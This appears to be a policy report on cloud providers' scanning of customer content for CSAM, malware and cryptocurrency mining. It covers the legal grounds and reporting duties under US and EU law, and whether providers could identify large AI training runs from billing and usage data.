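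Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran leaked PhotoDNA code on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and compared every photograph with every other. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24 per cent of the pairs that look the same to a person. At 175, it matched 32 pairs of different pictures and missed 18 per cent of the pairs that look the same. The researchers conclude that PhotoDNA falls short of the 2008 requirement by many orders of magnitude.

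The size of the shortfall depends on whether one counts comparisons or images. Their photographs form about 20 billion pairs, so a single false match is one error in 20 billion comparisons, fairly close to the famous figure. But a provider compares each upload with a whole list. If the list held a million images, the same error rate would produce a false flag for about one upload in 20,000. The 2008 requirement refers to images, not comparisons, so the criticism is fair on that reading.

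One false match is not enough to establish a rate, though, and portraits of celebrities look more alike than photographs in general. Matching also works much better in practice than this estimate would predict. Microsoft told the Commission that it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM. One false flag per 20,000 items would have meant roughly 480,000 false flags, or 18 for each real match. Microsoft said it lacked the data to calculate an error rate, but Google reported that reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items its hash matching flagged in the EU in 2023, and 10 of 1,834 in 2024. Google may use stricter thresholds, or rely more on exact hashes, than the laboratory tests did.

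Google's figure of about half a per cent is the share of its flags that were wrong, rather than the share of all scanned images. Meta reported 0.12 per cent for 2024, but it counted only items it restored, so an error that no user challenged might not be counted. All these figures come from the companies themselves.

The tests also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the system. Researchers who reverse-engineered PhotoDNA have since shown that an attacker can alter an image so that it no longer matches, or make an innocent-looking image that does match, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*.

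### Guessing at unknown images

A list cannot include an image that nobody has yet reported. To find new material, some companies use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples and then estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse. Google offers one called the Content Safety API, and Thorn, an American organisation that makes detection tools, has another. A detector for large training runs would probably have to work this way too.

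Classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching, and companies' accuracy figures can mislead. Thorn says its classifier can reach 99 per cent precision, which means 99 of every 100 flags are right. The Commission's report treats this as a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, but a false positive rate is the share of innocent images that the classifier flags. Suppose 100 of a million images are abusive. Wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the others would produce about 1,000 false flags, so even if the classifier found all 100 abusive images, only about 9 per cent of its flags would be right.

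Yubo, a social app that uses classifiers to look for new CSAM and adults who groom children, told the Commission that moderators took no action in 20 per cent of flagged cases in 2023 and 13 per cent in 2024. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* considers a system for detecting abusive accounts whose flags were right 95 per cent of the time but that missed half the abuse. According to the paper, a classifier for child abuse probably could not do as well, and even this performance would be inappropriate given the harm involved.

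In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin so that a doctor could examine it remotely. His phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. Hash matching would not have flagged the pictures, because they were new and so not on any list of known abuse images. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* notes that such an error can be devastating because many people rely on the same few accounts for many services.

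Companies use classifiers sparingly in private storage and mail. *Periodic notice Report 2*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that Google used them on Google Drive only for accounts it had already flagged as suspicious, and did not use them on Gmail. Microsoft did not use them on OneDrive, Outlook or Teams.

### Which services run the matching

Hash matching is common in services that store or send personal files. Google uses it in its mail and messaging services, and Amazon uses it in Amazon Photos. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA but was slower to apply hash matching to stored files. In eSafety's *World-first report shows leading tech companies are not doing enough*, Apple and Microsoft confirmed that they did not try to detect known material stored in iCloud and OneDrive. According to iTnews' *Platforms “doing shockingly little” to detect abuse material says eSafety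 Commissioner*, the gap at OneDrive was in files that users stored but did not share. Microsoft has since told eSafety that it has expanded its matching in OneDrive and in Outlook email attachments.

Much less is public about scanning on rented machines and in business storage. Amazon's transparency report for 2025 describes scanning in Amazon Photos but does not say whether Amazon scans files that customers keep on AWS. It mentions that AWS customers can buy Safer, Thorn's matching software, and run it on their own services. When hotlines sent notices involving AWS customers, the customers resolved 91 per cent of them without further intervention from Amazon.

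A letter to two US senators from Huseman (2024), an Amazon vice president, suggests why. Asked about intimate images shared without consent, he argued that hash matching for such images suits social sharing services but is not appropriate or feasible for Amazon. He added that AWS "supports and enables customers" to keep their own services safe. The letter does not cover CSAM, but it fits the same division of labour, in which the business that runs a photo-sharing site scans the photos and the company that rents it the servers does not.

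Microsoft and Google seem to have published no clear statement about file matching in Azure or in Google Cloud's rented storage. They may do some without announcing it. Google, at least, has the technology, since its malware scanner already opens copies of the disks of customers who use it.

Amazon Bedrock is the clearest exception. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the service may use hash matching or classifiers on images that customers send to AI models. If it detects apparent CSAM, it blocks the request and may report it to NCMEC. Here a cloud provider is scanning its business customers, but the scanning covers images sent to a model that AWS operates. AWS doesn't say there that it scans the machines customers use to train their own models.

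On the public evidence, CSAM matching is therefore a good precedent for inspecting what people upload to consumer services, but a weak one for inspecting what businesses do on rented computers. If AI governance divided responsibility the same way, the developer, not the cloud provider, would have the first duty to check.

### Amazon's finds in AI training data

Amazon also scans data that it collects from the public web to train its own models. NCMEC's *The work never stops* said that this scanning produced 1.1 million reports to NCMEC in 2025 and that they contained no actionable information. Other reports involving training data came to a little over 12,000. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called Amazon's volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

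A checkbox on NCMEC's form did not distinguish known abuse images in training data from newly generated ones. According to Stanford CIS, this led many people to misread the reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

Most of the finds turned out to be wrong. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) gave the exact total as 1,098,047 and said its staff had since reviewed the images, confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and found that the other 99.6 per cent were false positives. Amazon retracted those reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it had them. It says it has since added filters that substantially reduce errors.

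Amazon had scanned billions of items, so it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,800 of them. False flags still far outnumbered real finds, because CSAM made up a tiny share of the data. The rate was also far higher than one in 50 billion, at which a scan of that size would probably have produced no false flags. Amazon didn't name the hash function or the threshold in its letter, so we may be able to learn little about PhotoDNA from the result. NewsX's *How did Amazon detect so much child sexual abuse material* reported that Amazon compared the data with hashes of known CSAM and admitted that it tends to over-report to avoid missing anything.

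A loose threshold makes sense if a developer only leaves some harmless pictures out of its training data as a result, but much less sense if it also reports every flagged picture before anyone has looked at it, as Amazon did. No customer lost an account over these errors, because Amazon was scanning data it had gathered for its own models, not AWS customers' training data.

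## What legal grounds do providers give for scanning?

A provider needs some legal ground to look into a customer's files or machines, and the first is usually the contract. Privacy statutes in the United States and the EU also restrict what a provider may do, with exceptions mainly for security, consent and child protection. Amazon did not need a customer's permission to scan training data that it had collected for itself.

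### Contract terms on mining

Mining cryptocurrency is generally lawful in both places, so a provider that wants to keep it off its machines has to forbid it by contract. AWS's service terms of August 2025 allowed mining only with its "prior written approval", but by May 2026 AWS had removed that exception and banned mining entirely. The ban seems inconsistent with AWS's advice that customers who mine on purpose should silence the GuardDuty alert. Google requires written approval, and Microsoft added a similar requirement to its online services terms in December 2022.

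These clauses are unusually relevant to AI because they restrict a lawful activity. AWS does not have to prove that a particular miner has harmed anyone, because it has declined to rent out computers for mining. A provider could restrict large training runs in the same way, though it would more plausibly require notice or approval than ban them. The sceptics' point that training is legal is a good objection to relying on existing terms, but it would not stop a provider from adding a new one.

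### Harmful code, illegal content and the right to investigate

AWS's acceptable-use policy forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children, and attacks on the security of any computer or network. Google Cloud has similar prohibitions and bars customers from distributing "viruses, worms, Trojan horses" and other destructive items. Because Google's rule concerns distribution, a researcher who keeps a virus to study it would seem to comply. Microsoft also forbids illegal use and the distribution of malware. Neither AWS nor Google mentions cryptocurrency mining in its acceptable-use policy, though both deal with it elsewhere, and neither policy has a rule on training models.

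AWS reserves the right to "investigate any suspected violation of this Policy," and customers agree to help remedy any violation. Under the service terms, customers must also supply information about their content when AWS reasonably asks for it to verify compliance. If AWS reasonably believes that content breaks the law or a material term, it can ask the customer to remove it. AWS can remove or block the content itself after two business days, or without waiting if the content is illegal. It can also suspend an account immediately upon giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability.

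All of these powers are conditional. AWS can investigate under the policy only if it suspects a violation, and it can request information only to verify compliance with an existing rule.

### Promises not to look

The same companies promise to limit their own access to customers' content. In its customer agreement of June 2026, AWS promises not to access or use content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services", or to comply with the law or a binding government order. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a law journal note on government monitoring of AI computing, Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and says it responds only to valid legal demands.

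Lu finds Google less explicit than the other two. Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, the customer instructs Google to process its data to "provide, secure, and monitor the Services", and in other ways the customer specifies, for instance through Google's online console. Google may let its staff access the data only as "strictly necessary to comply with Instructions". Google therefore also limits access, but the limit depends on the customer's instructions, and by signing the addendum the customer instructs Google to secure and monitor the services.

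AWS's promise and its right to investigate are harder to reconcile. Neither document states whether an investigator may open a customer's files. AWS could argue that finding abusers falls under the exception for what is necessary to provide the service, but that reading would remove much of the promise's protection. On a narrower reading, AWS investigates through complaints, usage data and questions to the customer, which would fit the design of its Nitro System.

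Usage data mostly fall outside these promises. AWS does not count resource names, tags and permissions as customer content, and it may use information about how customers use its services to improve them. An older version of its customer agreement let AWS process this kind of account data, which it called "Service Attributes", to investigate fraud, abuse or violations of the agreement. A provider can therefore police mining by monitoring processor load or network traffic without breaking its promise about content, though opening files for the same purpose might break it.

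AWS promises not to use data about an individual account to compete with that customer's products. The promise would matter a great deal for training runs, because Amazon develops its own AI models and an estimate of a rival's run would be valuable to it. The promise restricts how Amazon uses such an estimate but does not stop AWS from making one.

When AWS scans content that customers submit, it discloses this in its terms. Bedrock's automated abuse detection may apply to other AWS services with generative AI features, and the list of those services grew from 13 to 26 between August 2025 and May 2026. One addition is an agent that helps customers adapt models in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. The term concerns features that generate output from prompts, so it doesn't give AWS general permission to inspect a training run. But the growth of the list shows that AWS can extend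 a disclosed form of scanning fairly quickly.

### What US statutes allow

Two federal statutes restrict what a provider may do with its customers' communications. The Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of communications in transit, except when a provider's staff do so as a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. Telephone companies relied on this exception to record callers who used electronic devices to avoid charges. Like those callers, a thief who mines cryptocurrency on somebody else's account takes a service without paying for it. The Act also permits interception if one party to the communication consents, and a provider can obtain that consent through sufficiently clear terms of service.

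The Stored Communications Act covers data at rest. It makes unauthorised access to a communications service a crime but exempts access that the service's provider authorises. A provider therefore doesn't commit this offence by looking at what customers store with it, though its contracts and other laws may still restrict such access.

The Act is stricter about disclosure. A provider that serves the public generally may not pass on the contents of customers' communications, but there are exceptions for consent, the protection of the provider's own rights or property, emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and reports of CSAM to NCMEC. Different rules apply to customer records, such as a name or hours of use. A provider may give those to a private organisation without an exception, but it needs an exception or a legal demand to give them to a government. Under this statute, then,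 AWS could tell a private research institute how many chips a developer had rented but could not volunteer the same figure to the Department of Commerce. (Its contract or another law might still forbid the first disclosure.)

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises a company to monitor its own information systems for a cybersecurity purpose despite any other law, and to monitor another organisation's systems with that organisation's written consent. It also authorises companies to share threat indicators with one another and with the government, and protects them from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow its rules.

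The definition of a threat limits all this to unauthorised efforts to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. It excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Malware and hidden cryptocurrency miners installed by intruders fit the definition. Mining openly on a machine the customer has paid for probably does not, even if it breaches the contract.

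Providers also cannot count on the 2015 act being in force. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November, but only until 30 January 2026. After that, it depends on further extensions. During a lapse, a provider can still use the older exceptions for protecting its own service, but it loses the broader authorisation and the protection from lawsuits for new monitoring.

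### Customer instruction and network security in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, which is information about identifiable people. It distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to process the data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. A cloud customer is usually the controller and its provider the processor. A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions.

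This explains the wording of Google's addendum. A company that has Google scan its machines for malware has, in legal terms, instructed its processor to do so. Google lists security scanning among the controls that customers may choose to use, and Google Cloud says its scan of memory and disks analyses only what is necessary to detect threats. The instruction is somewhat weak for Premium customers who never thought about the default setting, but they can change it.

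A provider that decides for itself to process personal data to police its platform is a controller under the GDPR. It needs its own legal ground and cannot rely on its customers' instructions alone. The most likely ground is legitimate interest, which requires that the processing be necessary for a lawful interest and that the affected person's rights not outweigh that interest. The GDPR's preamble recognises network and information security as such an interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate, and gives stopping malicious code and denial-of-service attacks as examples. A person can object to processing based on legitimate interest, but the provider may continue if it has compelling reasons.

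Security is a good legal ground for detecting cryptocurrency miners on stolen accounts. It would be a weaker ground for searching everyone's stored files, because that is more intrusive and most of those files pose no risk to the network.

### The EU's temporary exception for messages

Legitimate interest is not enough to justify scanning messages, because the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, generally forbids providers from monitoring communications or the associated traffic data unless the users consent or a law permits it. In December 2020, a change in EU telecoms law extended the directive to webmail and messaging apps. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU for CSAM, while Microsoft and Google said they would continue.

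The EU responded in 2021 with Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary legal exception (derogation) that lets messaging and webmail services search voluntarily for CSAM and for adults who groom children. Services must use the least intrusive technology available, assess its effect on privacy and provide for human oversight. The regulation lifts the directive's prohibition but does not supply a legal ground under the GDPR, so services need a GDPR ground as well.

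Lawmakers extended the derogation in 2024, to 3 April 2026. Without a further extension or a permanent law, a service that scans messages after that date without its users' consent risks breaching the directive. The split between Facebook and the others in 2020 suggests that providers would judge that risk differently from one another. Whether the derogation is extended or replaced matters a lot for child protection but hardly at all for training runs, because it covers only messaging services and the sexual abuse of children. It is more useful as an example of how EU lawmakers let private companies search confidential communications, which they did for a named purpose, under set conditions and until a fixed date.

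### A lawful customer who trains a large model

Suppose a developer rents enough chips for a frontier training run, pays its bills on time, uses lawfully obtained data and follows the provider's terms. The provider would like to know whether the developer is training a model and how large the run is.

The provider has no reason to investigate under the acceptable-use policies, because there is no suspected violation. AWS could not use its right to verify compliance either, because there is no rule on training for the developer to comply with. The exception to the two older US statutes for protecting the provider's property also fails, because the provider does not need to protect its property from a customer who is paying the agreed price. The 2015 act requires a cybersecurity threat, and an authorised customer using its own rented machines as intended does not pose one.

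Google's broad instruction to "monitor the Services" is for running and protecting the service, and Google would be stretching the words if it used them to classify a customer's work for a regulator. Legitimate interest in network security fails for the same reason. A provider could claim another legitimate interest, such as preventing its computers from contributing to a dangerous model. That would be a new argument, and the provider would have to show why it needed personal data at all.

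None of the existing grounds allows the provider to read this customer's code, weights or training data to look for a large run. Lu reports no public sign that the leading providers inspect the models their customers train.

The legal position is quite different for usage data. Providers have made few promises about their billing records, and they can use them to estimate the size of a run without intercepting a communication or opening a file. A company's chip-hours are not usually personal data under the GDPR, although the name of the employee who manages the account is. A provider therefore hardly needs a special legal ground to make a rough estimate, but it does need one to act on the estimate, for instance by suspending the customer or volunteering the customer's records to the US government.

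### What a new clause could supply

Providers can change their terms easily. AWS can change its customer agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect on posting, and customers accept it by continuing to use the service. If the service terms conflict with the customer agreement, the service terms prevail. A training clause in the service terms, alongside the mining ban, could therefore override the general promise about content, at least on paper. Google Cloud has added comparable provisions before. In February 2023 it added terms to enforce its acceptable-use policy, and in October 2024 it added a ground for suspension over generative AI safety and abuse.

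A clause on training could require customers to declare any run above a set number of operations, and allow the provider to check the declaration against usage data and give the result to a named authority. The duty to declare would give the provider a rule to enforce, and so a reason to investigate a customer who seemed to have broken it. The permission to disclose would supply the consent that the Stored Communications Act requires before a provider can volunteer records to the government. The clause would not require access to content, and a provider that limited it to usage data would avoid most of the conflict with its existing promises.

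A clause allowing scanning would still not let a provider see inside workloads protected by confidential computing, and it would not bind a developer that owns its data centre. A customer's consent also does not cover everyone whose data the customer holds, which is another reason to avoid inspecting content. Whether agreeing to such terms would weaken a customer's constitutional right to privacy is a separate question.

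The bigger obstacle is that providers have little reason to write the clause. Mining is a nuisance to them, but they want to rent out chips for training. The largest customers presumably negotiate their own contracts and could refuse the clause or move to a provider without one. AWS already has stronger tools than a declaration, since it may end an agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". AWS seems very unlikely to use either against a developer who spends billions of dollars, unless a government insisted.

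The table sets the existing practices beside the proposed one.

| Practice | Ground | Whose interest it mainly serves | Can the customer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's scan of memory and disks for miners and malware | Customer's instruction | The customer's | Yes, by switching it off |
| AWS GuardDuty's monitoring | Customer's choice to use it | The customer's | Yes |
| A provider's own policing of mining | Mining clause; protection of the service | The provider's, and that of customers with stolen accounts | No, but Google can approve mining |
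| Investigating suspected malware or illegal content | Acceptable-use policy; US and EU security exceptions | The provider's and potential victims' | No |
| CSAM matching in consumer photo storage | Terms of service; in the EU, also a GDPR ground | Children's, and the provider's reputation | Only by not using the service |
| CSAM matching in EU messages | Regulation 2021/1232 while in force, plus a GDPR ground | Children's, and the provider's reputation | Only by not using the service |
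| Abuse detection in Amazon Bedrock | Service terms | The provider's and the public's | Only by not using the service, for instance by running its own model |
| Estimating a lawful training run from usage data | Little needed to make the estimate; a new clause or law to enforce a limit or volunteer records to the US government | The public's | Under a clause, by negotiating or leaving; under a law, no |

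## What must providers report, and to whom?

A US provider that learns of CSAM on its service must report it to a national clearing house or risk a fine. Providers have no comparable duty to report malware on a customer's machine, because the main cybersecurity reporting laws in the United States and the EU cover serious incidents rather than what each customer runs. They have even less of a duty to report cryptocurrency mining. Even for CSAM, the law requires providers only to report and leaves detection up to them, which explains much about how the system performs.

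### What US law requires

The duty to report is in section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*. An older version of the section applied to anyone offering the public an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. The *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* shortened this to "providers", which a nearby section defines as the same two groups. Remote computing means computer storage or processing offered to the public, so the duty applies to companies that rent out servers as well as to social networks.

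A provider must report when it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation of federal laws on CSAM or, since 2024, on child sex trafficking or enticing children into sexual activity. It doesn't have to be sure that a crime took place, but it must know the facts, and having been able to find them isn't enough. It must report as soon as reasonably possible, with no fixed number of hours. If the facts indicate only that someone may be about to commit a CSAM offence, reporting is optional.

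Providers send reports to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs. NCMEC is legally a private non-profit organisation, though the Justice Department supports its work. It must make every report available to law enforcement. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress specified in December 2025 that this includes any supplemental data in the report.

The provider has to give its own contact details and report the facts, but it decides how much else to include. Section 2258A lists useful items, such as the suspect's email and internet addresses, the time of the upload, the location, the image and the complete message that contained it, but including them is "at the sole discretion of the provider". A company can therefore comply with the law by filing a report that is nearly useless to the police.

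Once it has filed a report, the provider must preserve the contents for a year, together with other files within easy reach that might give context. The period was 90 days until the U.S. Congress' *REPORT Act* (2024) lengthened it. The same act greatly increased the fines for a provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report:

| Failure to report | Before 2024 | Fewer than 100 million monthly users | 100 million or more |
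|---|---|---|---|
| First | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Later | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

These are maximum fines. A cloud provider might well fall in the lower band, since it has fewer customers than a large social network has users, but neither fine would be a significant expense for a company of Amazon's size. A companion section, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, protects providers from most lawsuits and criminal charges arising from reporting and preserving the material.

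Under its "Protection of Privacy" clause, Section 2258A does not require a provider to monitor its customers or their communications, or to look for the offences. Congress made this more explicit in 2018 by replacing "seek" with "search, screen, or scan for", which plainly covers hash matching. A provider can therefore be fined for not reporting CSAM it finds, but one that never looks has no duty to report until someone tells it about the material.

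### From a match to the police

Suppose a user in Ohio uploads a known abuse image to a photo service. The service's software matches the image's hash to one on a list, and an employee looks at the image and confirms the match. The company now certainly has actual knowledge. It sends the CyberTipline the image, the account's email address, and the IP address and time of the upload.

NCMEC's systems compare the file with those its staff have already labelled. There were 77.1 million of these by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. If the file is among them, nobody has to view it again. If it is new, an analyst labels it with the type of content and the child's approximate age. NCMEC works out where the offence took place, usually from the internet address, and refers the Ohio case to the local Internet Crimes Against Children task force, part of a network of police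 units that specialise in such offences. If NCMEC knew only that the user was somewhere in the United States, the report would go to federal agencies instead.

The task force still has to find out who was using the account. It normally needs a subpoena or a search warrant to get records from the photo service or the user's internet company, and a report with too little detail may not be enough to obtain one. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Meta (2026) described reports in which its software had classified a user claiming to be an adult as a child. The reports did not explain the classification well enough for the police to obtain authorisation for further records. Meta has since added an explanation of the software and at least 30 messages of conversation to such reports.

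The Ohio case is not typical, because 77 per cent of the reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC passes reports to police in 170 countries and territories. The American reporting duty in effect applies worldwide because so many of the companies are American.

### Who files the reports

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and all but about 170,000 came from companies. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only a little over 300 submitted reports that year, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total.

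Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked NCMEC which companies reported badly. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarised the answer for eight companies, which together filed 81 per cent of the reports. Other companies, including Google and Microsoft, filed the rest.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main complaints from NCMEC |
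|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Duplicates; weak reports on enticement and trafficking |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Many reports unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Too little substance in reports about chats |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Missing location or account details |
| X.AI | Over 135,000 | More than 90 per cent unusable at first |
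| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Location in only 4 per cent of reports |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Child victims in chats not identified |

The number of reports a company files depends more on how hard it looks than on how much abuse takes place on its service. Meta reasonably makes this point in its own defence, and Amazon's figures support it. Amazon filed 1,120,171 reports in 2025, all but 22,124 of them from scanning training data. Amazon Photos, which scans uploads, reported 21,437 images. If each image led to one report, fewer than 700 reports are left for everything else, including AWS. Hotlines could account for most of those, since Amazon confirmed and reported 595 items that hotlines had flagged. Amazon, one of the largest cloud providers in the world, therefore seems to learn of CSAM on rented machines mostly from outsiders.

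### How much of this the police can use

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough for the police to act on, and "informational" if it does not or if the image is already circulating widely. It counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. About four fifths of reports would then be usable, but the two figures add up to more than the number of reports received, and NCMEC doesn't explain why. A referral also reflects only NCMEC's judgement that the police could act. The police judged over 80 per cent of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be unusable. They may comment more often on bad reports than on good ones, so the unusable share of all Snapchat reports could be lower.

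More than a tenth of the companies' reports lacked enough information to establish where the offence happened. Companies also submit many duplicates. NCMEC counted 48 per cent of their 29.4 million images and 28 per cent of their 26.3 million videos as unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Meta began grouping copies of the same viral image into a single report, which it says contributed significantly to a fall in the overall number of reports in 2024.

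Large batches of poor reports can do harm because somebody has to sort them. Amazon's reports on its training data are the extreme case, since nearly all were false positives. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. This left the police with nothing to investigate, although collecting little is normally good privacy practice. Meta acknowledges that when it expanded scanning on Instagram in mid-2025, NCMEC and the police temporarily received many duplicate or near-duplicate reports.

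Widening the duty has had mixed effects. After the REPORT Act made enticement and trafficking reportable, reports of enticement rose by 158 per cent in 2025 to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323 per cent. NCMEC welcomes the trafficking figures as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies previously did not have to report. But Meta says the surge in enticement reports made it harder for the police to sort urgent cases from the rest. Meta and NCMEC agreed on a category for lower-priority reports, but a coding error at NCMEC sent those reports straight to the task forces. Meta says correcting the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45 per cent.

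The quality of reports improved quickly once a senator began investigating. By August 2026 NCMEC was satisfied that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people check images found on the public web before it reports them, and it includes the web address where each image came from. X.AI resubmitted its old reports with fuller user details. None of these changes required new technology, so Congress could probably have secured most of them years earlier by making some of the optional items compulsory.

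### Reporting and scanning in the EU

In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which include cloud computing according to the act's preamble. A host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned. The preamble gives child sexual abuse, human trafficking and terrorism as examples of such crimes. The act has applied to hosting services generally since February 2024.

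Article 18 is in some ways stricter than section 2258A. A host must report directly to the authorities on suspicion alone and hand over all the relevant information it has. Fines under the act can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for a large cloud provider is far more than a million dollars. Like the American law, Article 18 does not require hosts to look for crimes, and the act separately forbids general monitoring obligations. Article 18 also does not apply to a large training run as such, because that is not a crime.

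In May 2022, the European Commission proposed going further with a permanent regulation on child sexual abuse online. Hosting and messaging services would have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse on their services, and report what they found. If that was not enough, a court or an independent authority could issue a detection order compelling a service to scan. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, an order could last up to 24 months for CSAM and 12 months for grooming.

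This would be a true duty to search, which is the part EU lawmakers have been unable to agree on. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, gave up on a compromise and proposed dropping compulsory orders and making permanent the temporary exception that lets messaging services scan voluntarily.

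In March 2026 the Parliament rejected an extension of the temporary exception by 307 votes to 306. The exception expired on 3 April, which left voluntary scanning of messages without special legal cover in the EU for more than three months. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* reported that the EU restored the exception in July. The German news site netzpolitik.org, in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, calls the way this was done a procedural trick.

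By late September 2026 negotiators had agreed on a new EU centre against child sexual abuse, but not on whether services could be forced to scan private content. There was less dispute about public content, such as openly accessible cloud storage, which the centre would be allowed to search itself. In a confidential paper of 27 November, Ireland, by then chairing the Council, offered to accept detection orders limited to individual users or parts of a service if voluntary scanning also became permanent. heise online's *Chat scanning* gave 8 December as the date the talks were due to end. More than 600 scientists had urged lawmakers to allow scanning only of suspects a judicial authority had identified, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. The Internet Watch Foundation had argued in July that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake because the abuse is so widespread.

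The EU spent more than four years arguing over whether it could order companies to search private content for evidence of a crime that everybody condemns. A proposal to make them search for something lawful would presumably be harder to pass.

### Malware and mining

For malware, the main EU law is NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that member states apply through national legislation. A cloud provider must warn the national authority or response team within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally follow with a final report a month later. An incident is significant if it can severely disrupt the provider's service, cause it serious financial loss or do considerable damage to others. Under the detailed EU rules for cloud providers, a complete outage of a service for more than 30 minutes is a significant incident.

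The American counterpart is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires covered companies to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These requirements don't apply until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later postponed its target for finishing it from October 2025 to May 2026. The proposal covers, among other incidents, break-ins through a compromised cloud provider.

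Under both laws, harm triggers the duty to report. If Google's scanner finds a virus on one customer's rented machine, Google tells the customer, and neither law requires it to tell a government. If the virus spread and took a whole region of Google's cloud offline, Google would have to report the outage under NIS2, and it would list the virus as the cause.

None of these laws requires providers to report cryptocurrency mining as such. Mining by an intruder could be part of a reportable incident if it did enough damage, but a customer's mining in breach of contract is a matter between that customer and the provider. Other statutes may impose a narrower duty, particularly in countries that restrict mining. Detecting mining is therefore the scanning practice with the weakest link to any public authority, though it is also the one most similar to detecting a training run from usage data.

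### A duty to report without a duty to look

Under Section 2258A, a provider takes little legal risk whether or not it scans. If it doesn't scan, it will seldom learn of anything it has to report. If it does, it can safely send NCMEC everything its software flags, as Amazon did with its training data, because the fines are for failing to report and the law protects providers from most claims over the reports they make.

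Providers have an incentive not to look, but the largest consumer services scan anyway, presumably because they don't want to host such images and doing so would damage their reputations. By the end of 2025, only 78 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report had taken up the list of 12.1 million hashes that NCMEC offers. Some of the others may use a different list, or run services that hold few images.

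Cloud providers would probably give less voluntary help under a similar law for AI training. Few people would blame a provider for failing to notice a lawful training run, and the customer would rather it didn't notice. If the law required a report only when the provider knew a customer was training a very large model, the provider could avoid finding out. It could decline to classify workloads, or encourage customers to use confidential computing, and then truthfully say it did not know.

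Lawmakers could avoid this by tying the duty to something the provider necessarily knows, such as the chip-hours on a customer's bill. The US Commerce Department faced the same choice in its 2024 proposal on training runs. A rule could require a report above a set number of chip-hours and specify its contents, so that providers couldn't comply by filing an empty form. Providers would file far fewer reports than the CyberTipline receives, because few customers rent chips on that scale. But the rule would also cover companies that rent the same chips to run finished models for their users, so someone would still have to work out which customers were training models.

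## Can a provider recognise a large training run without reading customer data?

A provider can tell from its billing records which customers have rented enough chips for a frontier training run. It is harder to tell whether those customers are training a model or running a finished one for users, because the same chips can do both. To distinguish the two, the provider needs measurements from the chips or the power supply, and researchers have only recently begun to test whether such measurements work when a customer is trying to hide what they are doing.

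### What the bill shows

The formula for a run's total operations also gives the chip time that a run of a known size needs:

chip-hours = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600)

Suppose each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million.

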